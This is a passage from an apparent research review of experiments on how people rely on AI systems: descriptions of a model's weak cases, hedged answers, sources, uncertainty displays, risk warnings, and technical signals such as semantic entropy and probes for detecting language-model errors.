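Other experimenters deliberately give an AI a weakness, then tell participants about it or give them a chance to find it. The participants are in much the same position as Nadia when she reads a card about the outdated loan limit, so these experiments come closest to testing whether people make better decisions when they can see a system's limits.

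### Marking the weak cases

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested behaviour descriptions on 225 people from Mechanical Turk. Participants picked out fake hotel reviews, labelled satellite photographs or identified birds. In each task, one group worked alone and another saw a simulated AI's answers. A third group saw the same answers, along with a sentence such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance" on the kinds of case where the AI was weak.

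Each participant judged 30 cases, and seven of the AI's eight errors fell in ten of them.

| Cases | Hotel reviews | Satellite photographs | Birds | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ordinary cases | Any | Any | Any | 19 of 20 |
| 5 weak cases | Under 50 words | Clouds and glaciers | Cactus wrens and house wrens | 2 of 5 |
| 5 weaker cases | More than three exclamation marks | Meadows and golf courses | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers | 1 of 5 |

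People who saw only the AI's answers identified fewer of the woodpeckers correctly than people working alone, because they trusted the AI when it was wrong. Those who also saw the description did significantly better. The descriptions made no significant difference in the other five groups of weak cases.

The satellite photographs left little room for improvement, since people working alone were right on about 90% of them. The hotel review result is harder to explain. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. But a review is either real or fake, so if the AI is right on 20% of the marked reviews, the opposite answer is right on 80%. Participants could have got 26 out of 30 without reading any reviews, by reversing the AI's answer on the marked ones and copying it on the rest. They averaged less than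 22, the score they would have got by always copying the AI. Telling them that the opposite answer was usually right might have helped more than giving them a percentage.

On the ordinary cases, where the AI was nearly always right, people did better with its answers than without them in all three tasks. People who also saw the descriptions did not do significantly better than people who saw only the answers. Cabrera and colleagues still think the descriptions strengthened the benefit of the AI's answers, by making its errors seem confined to a few predictable groups. If they are right, telling people where an AI fails would reduce under-reliance as well as over-reliance.

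The same is true of overall accuracy. On the reviews, people with descriptions beat people working alone by somewhere between 6 and 22 percentage points, and on the birds they beat them narrowly. They did not significantly beat people who had the AI without descriptions in any task. With only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Ratings of trust in the AI did not differ significantly either.

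*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) used a real model and 272 participants, who guessed whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. The researchers trained a second model on the first one's mistakes and used it to sort the Californians into groups. Some participants saw the first model's accuracy for "similar individuals", for example 82.5%. Others saw a confidence score, a statement that the model was right 80% of the time, or just its prediction. A control group had no AI.

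The model was wrong on eight of the 40 cases. For four of these, the researchers made sure that the confidence score and the accuracy figure were both below 80%, which gave people good reason to doubt the answer. For the other four, both were misleadingly high. The table shows how each kind of information multiplied the odds that people would accept the model's answer, compared with seeing the prediction alone. For example, doubling the odds would raise acceptance from 80% to 89%.

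| What people saw | Average score | Model right | Model wrong, figure low | Model wrong, figure high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and "80% accurate" | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 (could be chance) | 1.3 (could be chance) |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

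Only the last two groups scored significantly better than people without AI, with about 33 right answers out of 40 instead of 31. They seem to have improved mainly by accepting more of the model's right answers, so the figures reduced under-reliance. They accepted fewer of its wrong answers when the figure was low but more when it was high, and over-reliance did not change significantly across all eight errors.

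Behzad and colleagues conclude that the accuracy figure calibrated people's trust slightly better than the confidence score did, but the differences between those two groups were not significant. It is clearer that people followed whichever figure they saw, so how appropriately they relied on the model depended on how reliable the figure was. The researchers chose the mix of fair and misleading figures, and a more reliable set would presumably have reduced over-reliance too. The screen did not explain what made individuals "similar", so in practice the accuracy figure was another uncertainty cue, and participants could not learn from it that the model was weak on, say, the self-employed.

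### Leaving people to spot the weak cases

In both experiments, someone else had already worked out which cases to mark. With a general card about the outdated limit, Nadia has to notice for herself that the card covers Ahmed's application.

Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, left people to work out even more for themselves. Participants played a commander in orbit around Mars who had to decide, with advice from an AI, whether to land a probe. For 90 of them, the AI was right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather, but nobody told them. Some saw only six charts of the planned landing, while others also saw the positions of the navigation satellites, any dust storms and the angle at which the craft would enter the atmosphere.

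People who saw these conditions followed wrong advice significantly less often, though still roughly 40% of the time. They also tended to follow right advice more often. Appropriate reliance requires both, and here it took more mental effort. But the result doesn't show that anybody had discovered the AI's weakness. Participants may simply have seen a storm and decided against landing, whatever the AI advised. They had also seen the AI's own assessment of whether the conditions were risky, which was always correct.

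*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024), a follow-up with 180 people that reused some of the earlier data, compared this information with a one-sentence explanation of the AI's advice. Participants made the right decision about 70% of the time with neither, and about 80% with one or both. People who got only the explanation changed their minds to agree with the AI slightly more often. According to the abstract, seeing the conditions also helped people pinpoint when the AI erred, but the results don't include a measure of this.

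### Steering around a fault

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes people who understood a limit and made use of it. Participants defended a base in a small scenario in the strategy game StarCraft 2 and could let an AI agent help. The researchers had planted a fault that made the agent fail in about a third of the attack waves. In one version, whenever an enemy was in the bottom-left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines, the agent stopped shooting and just walked towards the enemy.

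Players studied recordings of the agent alongside explanations of which factors had led to each action. An experimenter guided them through the interface and had them read the explanations aloud and reflect on them. Afterwards, players scored higher and were better at choosing when to use the agent. Many also positioned their own units to draw enemies out of the bottom-left quarter, so that the agent would keep working.

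The players went further than overriding a wrong output, which is all Nadia can do. They changed the situation so that the system would not fail, as a caller does by walking to a window. Users of other AI systems could sometimes do the same. For example, a doctor whose model does badly on blurred X-rays could take a sharper X-ray before running the model.

The planted fault was unusually easy to exploit because it was a fixed rule, so anyone who knew the rule could predict every failure. Knowing that the flu model is weak with children doesn't let users do that. The players also received far more coaching than most users of a product would accept. Druce and colleagues give their results only as charts, without the number of participants, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

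Some players understood the explanation of the fault and still rejected it, because no human would fail that way. This could be a problem for real seams too, since the actual cause of an error may sound much less likely than a wrong one. Other players decided after a few failures that the agent was terrible and were reluctant to use it at all.

### Reasons that reassure

An explanation of why a system makes mistakes may stop people from giving up on it. In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003), students looked for a camouflaged soldier in slides of open country with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless the researchers had explained why it might err. Knowing the reason increased both their trust in the aid and their reliance on it.

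That is good if the aid deserves it, but knowing why an aid makes errors does not show which of its answers are wrong. Suppose the reason is that shadows can look like people. A student might check each slide for shadows, which would be useful, or might feel that the errors now make sense and follow the aid on every slide. If the aid is poor, the designers' honesty would then lead the student to rely on it too much. The card about active loans is probably safer, because it gives Nadia a way to find the affected applications as well as a reason for the errors.

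### Teaching people a language model's weak spots

People use chatbots for so many tasks that designers would struggle to mark every weak case, but they could teach users the weak spots beforehand. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt by Mozannar and colleagues (2023). Software grouped a model's errors and described each group in words, and participants then learned when to avoid the model. The lessons made people more accurate at classifying pictures with an image-recognition model, but not at answering test questions with GPT-3.5.

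To find out why, Stringham and colleagues first checked whether the errors formed patterns worth teaching, using two measures. *Coverage* is the share of the model's errors that fall in a group. The *error ratio* is the number of wrong outputs in the group divided by the number of right ones. The table applies both measures to the earlier examples of a thousand loan applications and a hundred patients.

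| Rule | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Check every loan application | 200 of 200 errors (100%) | 200 ÷ 800 = 0.25 |
| Check the applications affected by the old limit | 160 of 200 errors (80%) | 160 ÷ 40 = 4 |
| Check every child the flu model assesses | 6 of 10 errors (60%) | 6 ÷ 14 = 0.43 |

The first rule covers every error but does not separate errors from correct outputs. The rule about children falls just below the minimum error ratio of 0.5 that Stringham and colleagues used, though they accept that a lower ratio may justify a warning in medicine.

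Some error patterns were worth teaching by this standard. On a set of 4,900 school maths problems, GPT-3.5 had five groups of problems where it was weak, which together contained 38% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one such group, with 11% of its errors, so a user who learned that pattern would have no warning of the other 89%. Both models are now old, and as models improve, their remaining errors may become harder to summarise in a rule. Automatic methods also had mixed success in finding the weak groups.

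Stringham and colleagues also argue that accuracy is the wrong test of teaching, because someone may know that a model is likely to get an equation wrong and still be unable to solve it. In their user study, the lessons made people better at predicting whether the model would succeed, but did not show the same benefit for the combined accuracy of person and model.

This measures learning fairly, but the claim about seamful design is about decisions. An experiment that gave participants something better to fall back on, such as a calculator or a colleague, might find a larger benefit.

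*Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026), a research agenda for data visualisation, proposes galleries of a model's failures that would let users see the patterns for themselves, but it reports no test of the idea. Galleries seem most promising where a few patterns account for most of the errors, as they do for Loandao.

### Keeping the information true

Cabrera et al. and Druce et al. built in the weaknesses themselves, so they did not have to look for them. A real developer may not know where a model is weak, and an update may change where it is weak.

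Cabrera and colleagues reply that developers often know about failures they can't easily fix. They cite interviews in which practitioners fixed one problem and the model then started failing in unrelated ways, and they note that the data needed for a fix can be expensive or hard to get. They suggest that developers rerun their tests after updating a model and release new descriptions with it. This would also help experienced users, whose knowledge of the old version could otherwise mislead them.

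That seems right, but it means the developer must do this work for every version, because an outdated description can be worse than none. Suppose the bank fixes Loandao, so that it is right on 95% of the 200 applications the old limit affected, but forgets to remove the card. Nadia would keep deciding those applications herself and get 140 right, when Loandao would have got 190.

Users also have to recognise the cases a description covers. The StarCraft players could do this after practising with a simple rule, but people in the Mars experiment still followed a lot of wrong advice even though they could see the weather. Software can avoid this problem by marking the cases automatically. It can easily count exclamation marks or active loans, and it could show the sentence about woodpeckers whenever the AI's answer was one of the two species. But software that can recognise the weak cases can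 usually send them straight to a person, as the bank could with Ahmed's application, so descriptions are most valuable for cases that only the user can recognise.

### Percentages and outdated rules

Most of the weaknesses participants learned about were statistical, such as 40% accuracy on short reviews. The card about active loans shows a mismatch with the bank's own rules, so Nadia knows which way Loandao is likely to err. If her manager questioned her decision, the mismatch would also support her case much better than a percentage would. The planted fault in StarCraft is somewhat closer to the loan case because it was a definite rule, but the players did not have to justify their decisions to anyone.

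People might act on an organisational seam more readily than on a percentage, because they can check it against a rulebook. But they might be slower to overrule a system their employer has approved. Testing this would require working loan officers, a real set of lending rules and a system that had not been updated to match those rules.

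## Experiments on uncertainty cues and warnings in chatbots

Designers can't mark in advance every case that a chatbot will handle poorly, but they can attach an uncertainty cue to a particular answer, such as a hedge or a highlighted phrase. They can also add a risk warning, such as "AI can make mistakes". Experiments on cues often record which answers people accept, while experiments on warnings more often measure trust.

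### Hedged answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedging in a preregistered experiment, committing to their analysis before collecting the data. The 404 participants answered medical questions with help from a language model. Hedges reduced over-reliance and made people's own answers more accurate, especially when the wording was in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but". Perhaps first-person wording worked better because people take an impersonal hedge to be about medicine in general rather than the answer in front of them.

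The gain in accuracy is notable because many earlier cues produced none. In a real product, the gain would depend on whether the model hedges more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% for "I'm quite sure it's". All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the smaller differences could easily be chance. "I would answer it's" expresses no particular degree of confidence, yet people relied on it 68% of the time, as often as on "I'm fairly sure it's", so a chatbot that never hedges may seem fairly sure of everything.

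*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. The *calibration gap* is how much less closely people's confidence matches the model's accuracy than the model's own confidence does. The *discrimination gap* is how much less well people's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones than the model's does. Both gaps narrowed for all three models when the researchers matched the type of explanation to the model's confidence in each answer. They found this by applying a selection rule to data from an experiment they had already run, so the result still needs a direct test.

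Wording that reflects a chatbot's confidence score can be no more informative than the score itself. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a right answer to a factual question typically gets a higher score than a wrong one about 70% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% if scores were random.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked, and many also link to sources. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), researchers first watched 16 people use ChatGPT while they thought aloud. Participants ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and nine of the 13 where it was wrong. They said that explanations, sources and contradictions influenced how much they relied on it.

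The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An imaginary chatbot called Theta also answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither.

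| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 78% | 45% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 52% |

In the first row, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible. The low accuracy in the last column is therefore a poor guide to ordinary use, but comparisons between the rows are still informative.

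Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, much as in the older experiments. Sources made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which is what appropriate reliance requires. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the reduction in acceptance of wrong answers.

Most of the 308 participants (189) never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Even they usually accepted Theta's mistake, although the linked pages tended to be accurate.

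Sources also affected people who didn't read them. Several participants said that links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected an answer because it had none. Rejecting an answer without sources could be sensible if a chatbot omits them mainly when it can't find any, but whether Theta included links had nothing to do with whether its answer was right.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the Brazil example, Theta answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. The researchers had not planned the contradictions, and with only three, differences between the questions might account for some of the gap.

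Users failed to catch seven in ten wrong answers even when the answers contained contradictions, which should be as easy to spot as a maze route that crosses a wall. Training a model to write more consistently might also remove these clues without correcting the underlying errors.

### Marking part of an answer

A chatbot's answer can contain several claims, some much more doubtful than others. A single score for the whole answer leaves users to guess which claims are doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detailed cues would help. They gave eight difficult medical questions to 192 people who had used language models but did not work in medicine. Each question came with a language model's answer, and four of the eight answers were correct. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding.

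A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty cue, and the rest saw one of three displays:

- A bar gave one uncertainty score for the whole answer.
- A diagram broke the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.
- Red shading marked individual words, with darker red for words to which the model had given a lower probability.

The shading increased agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%, but the bar and the diagram had no significant effect. The next table compares these results with those for Theta. It shows the change in percentage points relative to people who saw a bare answer (for Theta) or an answer without uncertainty cues (for the medical experiment).

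| Addition to the answer | Questions | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | General knowledge | +11 | +5 |
| Sources | General knowledge | +6 | −10 |
| Score for the whole answer | Medical | −6 | +3 |
| Diagram with scores | Medical | −1 | 0 |
| Shaded words | Medical | +6 | +6 |

None of the three displays significantly changed how many questions people got right. Shading made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones, by almost the same amount, so their accuracy did not improve. With the whole-answer score, people accepted fewer right answers and more wrong ones, but these changes could be due to chance.

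People who saw the diagram checked the model's answers less often. They opened a link on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no cue, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants used the diagram itself as a check. Those who saw it opened links and searched more often when the model was wrong than when it was right, so they may have been better at choosing which answers to check, even though they checked fewer.

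The groups differed in scoring method as well as type of display. The shading used word probabilities from inside the model, while the bar and diagram used scores that the model wrote when prompted. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that, in practice, each level of detail needs its own scoring method. That is reasonable for choosing between current designs, but the experiment can't separate the effect of detail from that of the scoring method or the visual form.

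Word probabilities are also a poor measure of what a reader wants to know. A model may give a word a low probability because several synonyms would fit, or give a false date a high one. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, cite more encouraging work in which highlighting the code that programmers were likely to edit helped them finish faster. They also cite a study where highlighting uncertain text reduced over-reliance but made people reject more correct answers. Highlights evidently vary in their effects, so a company would have to test its own.

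### What people think "confident" means

Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151. The interviewees all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what its confidence meant. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer followed its source. Several switched between these meanings in a single interview.

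One participant thought a confident chatbot had already checked its answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that." A patient who takes 85% confidence in a drug dose to mean "probably right" still has good reason to look the dose up, but looking it up seems pointless to a patient who takes the same accurate number to mean "already checked".

Warren and colleagues showed each participant a screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. In one wrong answer, the chatbot recommended watering a snake plant every day. Most participants also saw a confidence label, a percentage, a set of source icons, or sources combined with cautious or confident wording. Where the screenshot indicated confidence, the researchers varied the level of confidence independently of whether the answer was right.

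On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers with high-confidence indicators at 3.77 and those with low-confidence indicators at 3.62. They also rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong answers at 3.62. The indicators carried no information, but they influenced ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. Both effects were small.

Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. Trust fell more among people who had seen high-confidence indicators, which Warren and colleagues take as a reason for chatbots to express confidence conservatively. Those people may have lost more trust partly because they had more to lose. Participants also only rated a screenshot, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have watered the plant every day.

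The survey suggests that many people prefer evidence from outside the chatbot. Nearly 95% of respondents checked answers at least sometimes, most often by looking online or reading the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common methods. These self-reports may overstate how often people check, especially given that 189 people in the Theta experiment never clicked a link.

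### Telling people what to check

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to turn uncertainty cues into a plan for checking an answer. Their system marks doubtful words, passages and relationships between statements, then ranks them in a side panel. Selecting one opens a card that explains why it may be wrong and suggests a next step, such as searching for a source or asking another model. The card resembles a Reflection Card written for a single answer, but software generates it, and it can be wrong.

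Eighteen people each used U-Lens and a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. The order of the two systems varied, and people checked a different text with each. They imagined preparing background material for a group assignment and could make only five checks before passing a text to a teammate.

| Outcome | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
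| Checks spent on something that contained no error | 1.75 of 5 | 0.13 of 5 |
| Right judgements about the items checked | 62.5% | 72.5% (could be chance) |
| Quality of the handover note, out of 5 | 2.75 | 3.59 |

U-Lens helped people choose what to check but may not have helped them judge what they found. Participants with U-Lens could open Wikipedia or consult another model. They chose the recommended action in 43 of 90 checks, so they did not simply follow the recommendations.

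One participant objected that ordinary labels left open "what exactly are you questioning?" An explanation, such as that the answer may have confused two places, gives the reader something specific to look up. The advantage Mei and colleagues found came from both this extra guidance and better targeting, and the study can't separate the two. It also can't show how well U-Lens would work on a nearly faultless answer, because it used 18 young participants and texts that the researchers had screened to contain a moderate number of errors.

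Some participants worried about errors outside the marked passages. One admitted they would never verify a false sentence that U-Lens failed to mark. Another spent extra time looking for problems U-Lens might have missed. The experiment measured wasted checks but not whether people overlooked more errors in the unmarked text.

### Why cues reassure

Any cue that marks some answers as doubtful also makes the others look safer. Whether that reassurance is justified depends on how many errors the cue leaves unmarked. Suppose a chatbot gives a doctor 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and she finds every error in the answers she checks. Without a cue, she checks half of the answers at random. With a cue that marks 30 answers, she checks only those 30.

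| Cue | Answers checked | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Marks 30 answers, including 14 errors | 30 | 14 | 6 |
| Marks 30 answers at random, including 6 errors | 30 | 6 | 14 |

With the useful cue, she makes fewer checks and catches more errors, so she is right to relax about the unmarked answers. The random cue saves her just as much time but makes her miss four more errors than she would with no cue. She can tell the two cues apart only if she sometimes checks unmarked answers.

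This may explain part of what happened in the medical experiment. Readers who see a few red words can reasonably infer that the plain words are safe, even if the model gave a high probability to something false. Villavicencio and colleagues describe the shading as local reassurance. The diagram could also reassure people, by making the answer look as though somebody had already analyzed it and weighed the arguments. People who had not checked often commented that the AI's answer seemed complete or reliable.

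People may also think better of a chatbot that shows uncertainty. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees described a low-confidence label as a sign that the company was at least trying to be open. That is a fair judgement of the company's honesty, but it is not evidence that the next answer is right. Similarly, students in the earlier camouflage experiments relied more on an imperfect aid once they knew why it might make mistakes.

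First-person hedges seem less likely to reassure users, perhaps because they express doubt about the answer and include nothing that looks like a check. A hedge on one answer could still make the next, unhedged answer sound more certain. To test this, researchers would need to compare how certain the same unhedged answers sound to users when they come from a chatbot that sometimes hedges and from one that never does.

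### Warnings about the whole chatbot

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether a fuller warning would do more than the usual line. They recruited 500 American adults for a preregistered experiment on using chatbots for health information. The comparison group saw only "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chat. The other four groups first read a series of cards about risks, with examples of bad answers:

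1. Risks of language models in general.
2. Risks of using language models for health.
3. General risks, preceded by cards explaining how language models work and why this causes problems.
4. Health risks, preceded by the same kind of explanation.

Every card stayed on screen for at least five seconds, and participants had to rate its importance. They then saw the same five scripted conversations about diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating.

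People who had read the cards trusted chatbots less than the comparison group did, averaging 2.73 against 3.13 on a five-point scale. The difference is 0.45 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. Health-specific cards lowered trust somewhat more than general ones. Explaining how language models work had no clear additional effect.

Zhou and colleagues had also expected the cards to make people more confident in deciding when to use a chatbot. But average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Many participants wrote that they should verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how, which Zhou and colleagues describe as caution without clear action.

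People also responded differently to the cards. Those who knew more about language models became more confident about when to use them after reading the cards. Those who knew less started with more trust in chatbots and lost more of it. People who disliked analytical thinking became less confident about when to use a chatbot. These comparisons were exploratory, and Zhou and colleagues measured knowledge with only two questions. Of the ten comparisons they ran, only the link between knowledge and confidence would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple tests.

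The cards made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot over a search engine for medical questions and for help living with an impairment. For emotional companionship, people preferred the chatbot with or without the cards. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the benefits of companionship, such as an immediate reply without judgement, are easier to perceive than the risks. Cards about false information may also seem irrelevant to somebody who wants company.

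The experiment can't show whether "AI can make mistakes" has any effect, because the comparison group saw that line too and no group went without a warning. It also can't show whether the cards improved anybody's decisions, because participants never had to accept or reject an answer. Trust fell by 0.4 points, but that doesn't show it became better calibrated. If people responded by ignoring answers at random, they could do worse, as Nadia did with her general warning.

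The cards might have done better on a different outcome measure. Someone who asks a doctor about a diabetes drug instead of following a chatbot has made a sensible decision, even if the chatbot was right. Zhou and colleagues point out that patients often can't verify a medical answer and may do better to ask which questions are suitable for a chatbot. To test whether warnings help with that choice, researchers could give people a set of health problems, let them choose between a chatbot, a search engine and a nurse, and have clinicians assess the choices.

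Earlier experiments on disclaimers had slightly more encouraging results. Villavicencio and colleagues cite work by Metzger and colleagues (2024) in which disclaimers about a model's limitations reduced excessive trust. Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that a persistent disclaimer can reduce over-reliance, though the effect varied with the task and the user. Neither summary gives enough detail to tell whether the disclaimers also led people to reject more correct answers.

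### Whether people stop noticing

People who see the same warning every day may well stop noticing it, a process called *habituation*. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, cites a 2016 paper on habituation to computer security warnings, *From Warning to Wallpaper* by Anderson and colleagues. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that AI disclaimers carry the same risk because identical wording appears under many different answers. It adds that some users may take a disclaimer as a sign of openness and trust the chatbot more.

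These predictions are plausible, but the experiments described here don't test habituation directly. Zhou and colleagues showed people the cards once and measured their reactions immediately. A proper test would follow people for several weeks, give some a fixed disclaimer and others a changing one, and plant errors near the beginning and end. If only the group with the fixed disclaimer became worse at catching errors, habituation would be a likely explanation.

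People's reports of whether they noticed a warning can be unreliable. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants learned before a conversation that the chatbot intended to persuade them, and 79% of them remembered this at the end. Others saw only a label identifying the chatbot as AI. In a group that saw no label, 30% still reported seeing one, so a high recall rate can partly reflect guessing or expectation. The disclosure of intent reduced persuasion, which shows that a warning about the chatbot's aim in a conversation can change how people respond. This result does not show that such a warning helps people spot false answers.

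Noticing a warning may not be enough either. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 669 writers received an AI version of a paragraph about their political views. Some had to acknowledge a pop-up, such as one warning that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, before receiving the AI's version and again before choosing between it and their own.

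Without a pop-up warning, 23% of writers edited the AI's paragraph and 58% strictly preferred it to their own. The pop-ups did not reliably change either figure. Writers may have dismissed them without reading them, or they may have thought the AI's paragraph stated their views fairly and seen no reason to reject it because of a general warning. Marking the sentence that made a writer sound more extreme would have better tested whether she objected to the distortion.

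Users seem to want more specific warnings. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) found that people disliked vague phrases such as "AI can make mistakes" and preferred direct advice to verify results. Most already knew that AI makes errors, although new users may need more reminders, according to the study. These preferences don't show that people would follow the advice, but they are consistent with the lack of clear plans among Zhou and colleagues' participants.

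One response is to show a warning only when something in the conversation calls for it. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a tool that does this, and participants generally liked it. They found warnings most useful when they identified a specific problem and matched the harm an error might cause. But 13 people described at least one warning as false, irrelevant, overcautious or inconsistent, and 13 complained about how often or when warnings appeared, with six making both complaints. One participant wanted the tool to highlight which part of an answer the model had made up, known as a hallucination. The tool would then need to locate the error, which is much harder than recognising a medical question.

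## Whether AI systems can detect and report their own limits

A tool can mark the doubtful part of an answer only if something measurable tends to differ between right and wrong answers. For language models, developers can look at token probabilities, prompt the model for a confidence estimate, compare several answers to the same question, or examine the model's internal states.

To test such a signal, researchers collect answers they know to be right or wrong and calculate the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. Tossing a coin scores 50% and a perfect signal scores 100%.

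### Where the signals come from

Before adding each token, a language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Software can average the logarithms of the chosen tokens' probabilities over the whole answer to get a single score. This takes little extra computation, since the model has already calculated the probabilities. But as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, users see only the generated text.

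Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence, for example as a percentage after the answer. This method can be used with any chatbot, but the percentage is generated text, like the answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that training teaches a model how people sound when they are confident, but not whether such people tend to be right.

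*HalluScan* (2026) describes how to compute *semantic entropy*, a measure of how much a model's repeated answers to a question differ in meaning. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. Software then groups the answers that mean the same thing, using another model to check whether each implies the other. The entropy is −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is each group's share of the answers. If ten answers all give 1889 as the year, the entropy is 0. If eight give 1889 and two give 1887, it is about 0.5, and if all ten differ, it is about 2.3. The method needs no labelled data, but the model has to answer each question several times.

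A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's internal states. Researchers run the model on questions with known answers, save the numbers from one of its layers, and train the classifier on them to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The company that runs a closed model can build a probe for it, but customers usually can't.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detection methods on 17 datasets. The table shows the AUROC of four of these methods for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model.

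| Signal | Questions | Maths | Summaries | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 76% | 78% | 64% | 83% |
| Stated confidence | 68% | 66% | 56% | 54% |
| Semantic entropy | 63% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| Probe | 81% | 83% | 67% | 93% |

The probe did best of the four, but Li and colleagues had trained it on 60% of the answers in each dataset, which gave it an advantage on tasks of the same kind. Semantic entropy did surprisingly badly. Two other methods that compared the same five sampled answers reached 73% and 74% on questions, so the fault may lie more in the grouping step than in asking repeatedly. The main results cover only models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind the best-known chatbots.

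A probe's performance on unfamiliar tasks matters because nobody can label examples of everything people ask a chatbot. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions, using the model's internal states before it began to answer. The probes also predicted success on other sets of knowledge questions better than the model's stated confidence did. But *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) cites work in which probes carried over between similar tasks, such as recalling different kinds of fact, and failed on tasks of a different type.

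A model's internal states can indicate its accuracy better than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models it tested contained a well-calibrated estimate of their accuracy, but that this estimate was almost unrelated to their stated confidence. Steering the stated confidence towards the internal estimate considerably reduced the calibration error.

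### Mistakes that repeat

A model's repeated answers can agree and still be wrong. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 extra answers to each question that a model got wrong. They called an error *self-consistent* if all the answers meant the same thing. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy detected the other errors with an AUROC of 82% to 92%, but the self-consistent ones with an AUROC of 36% to 54%.

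That contrast is nearly true by definition, since the researchers sorted the errors by whether the answers disagreed. The frequency of each kind is more informative. In a comparison of models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones but about as many self-consistent errors. If this continues, asking a model the same question again will catch a shrinking share of its mistakes.

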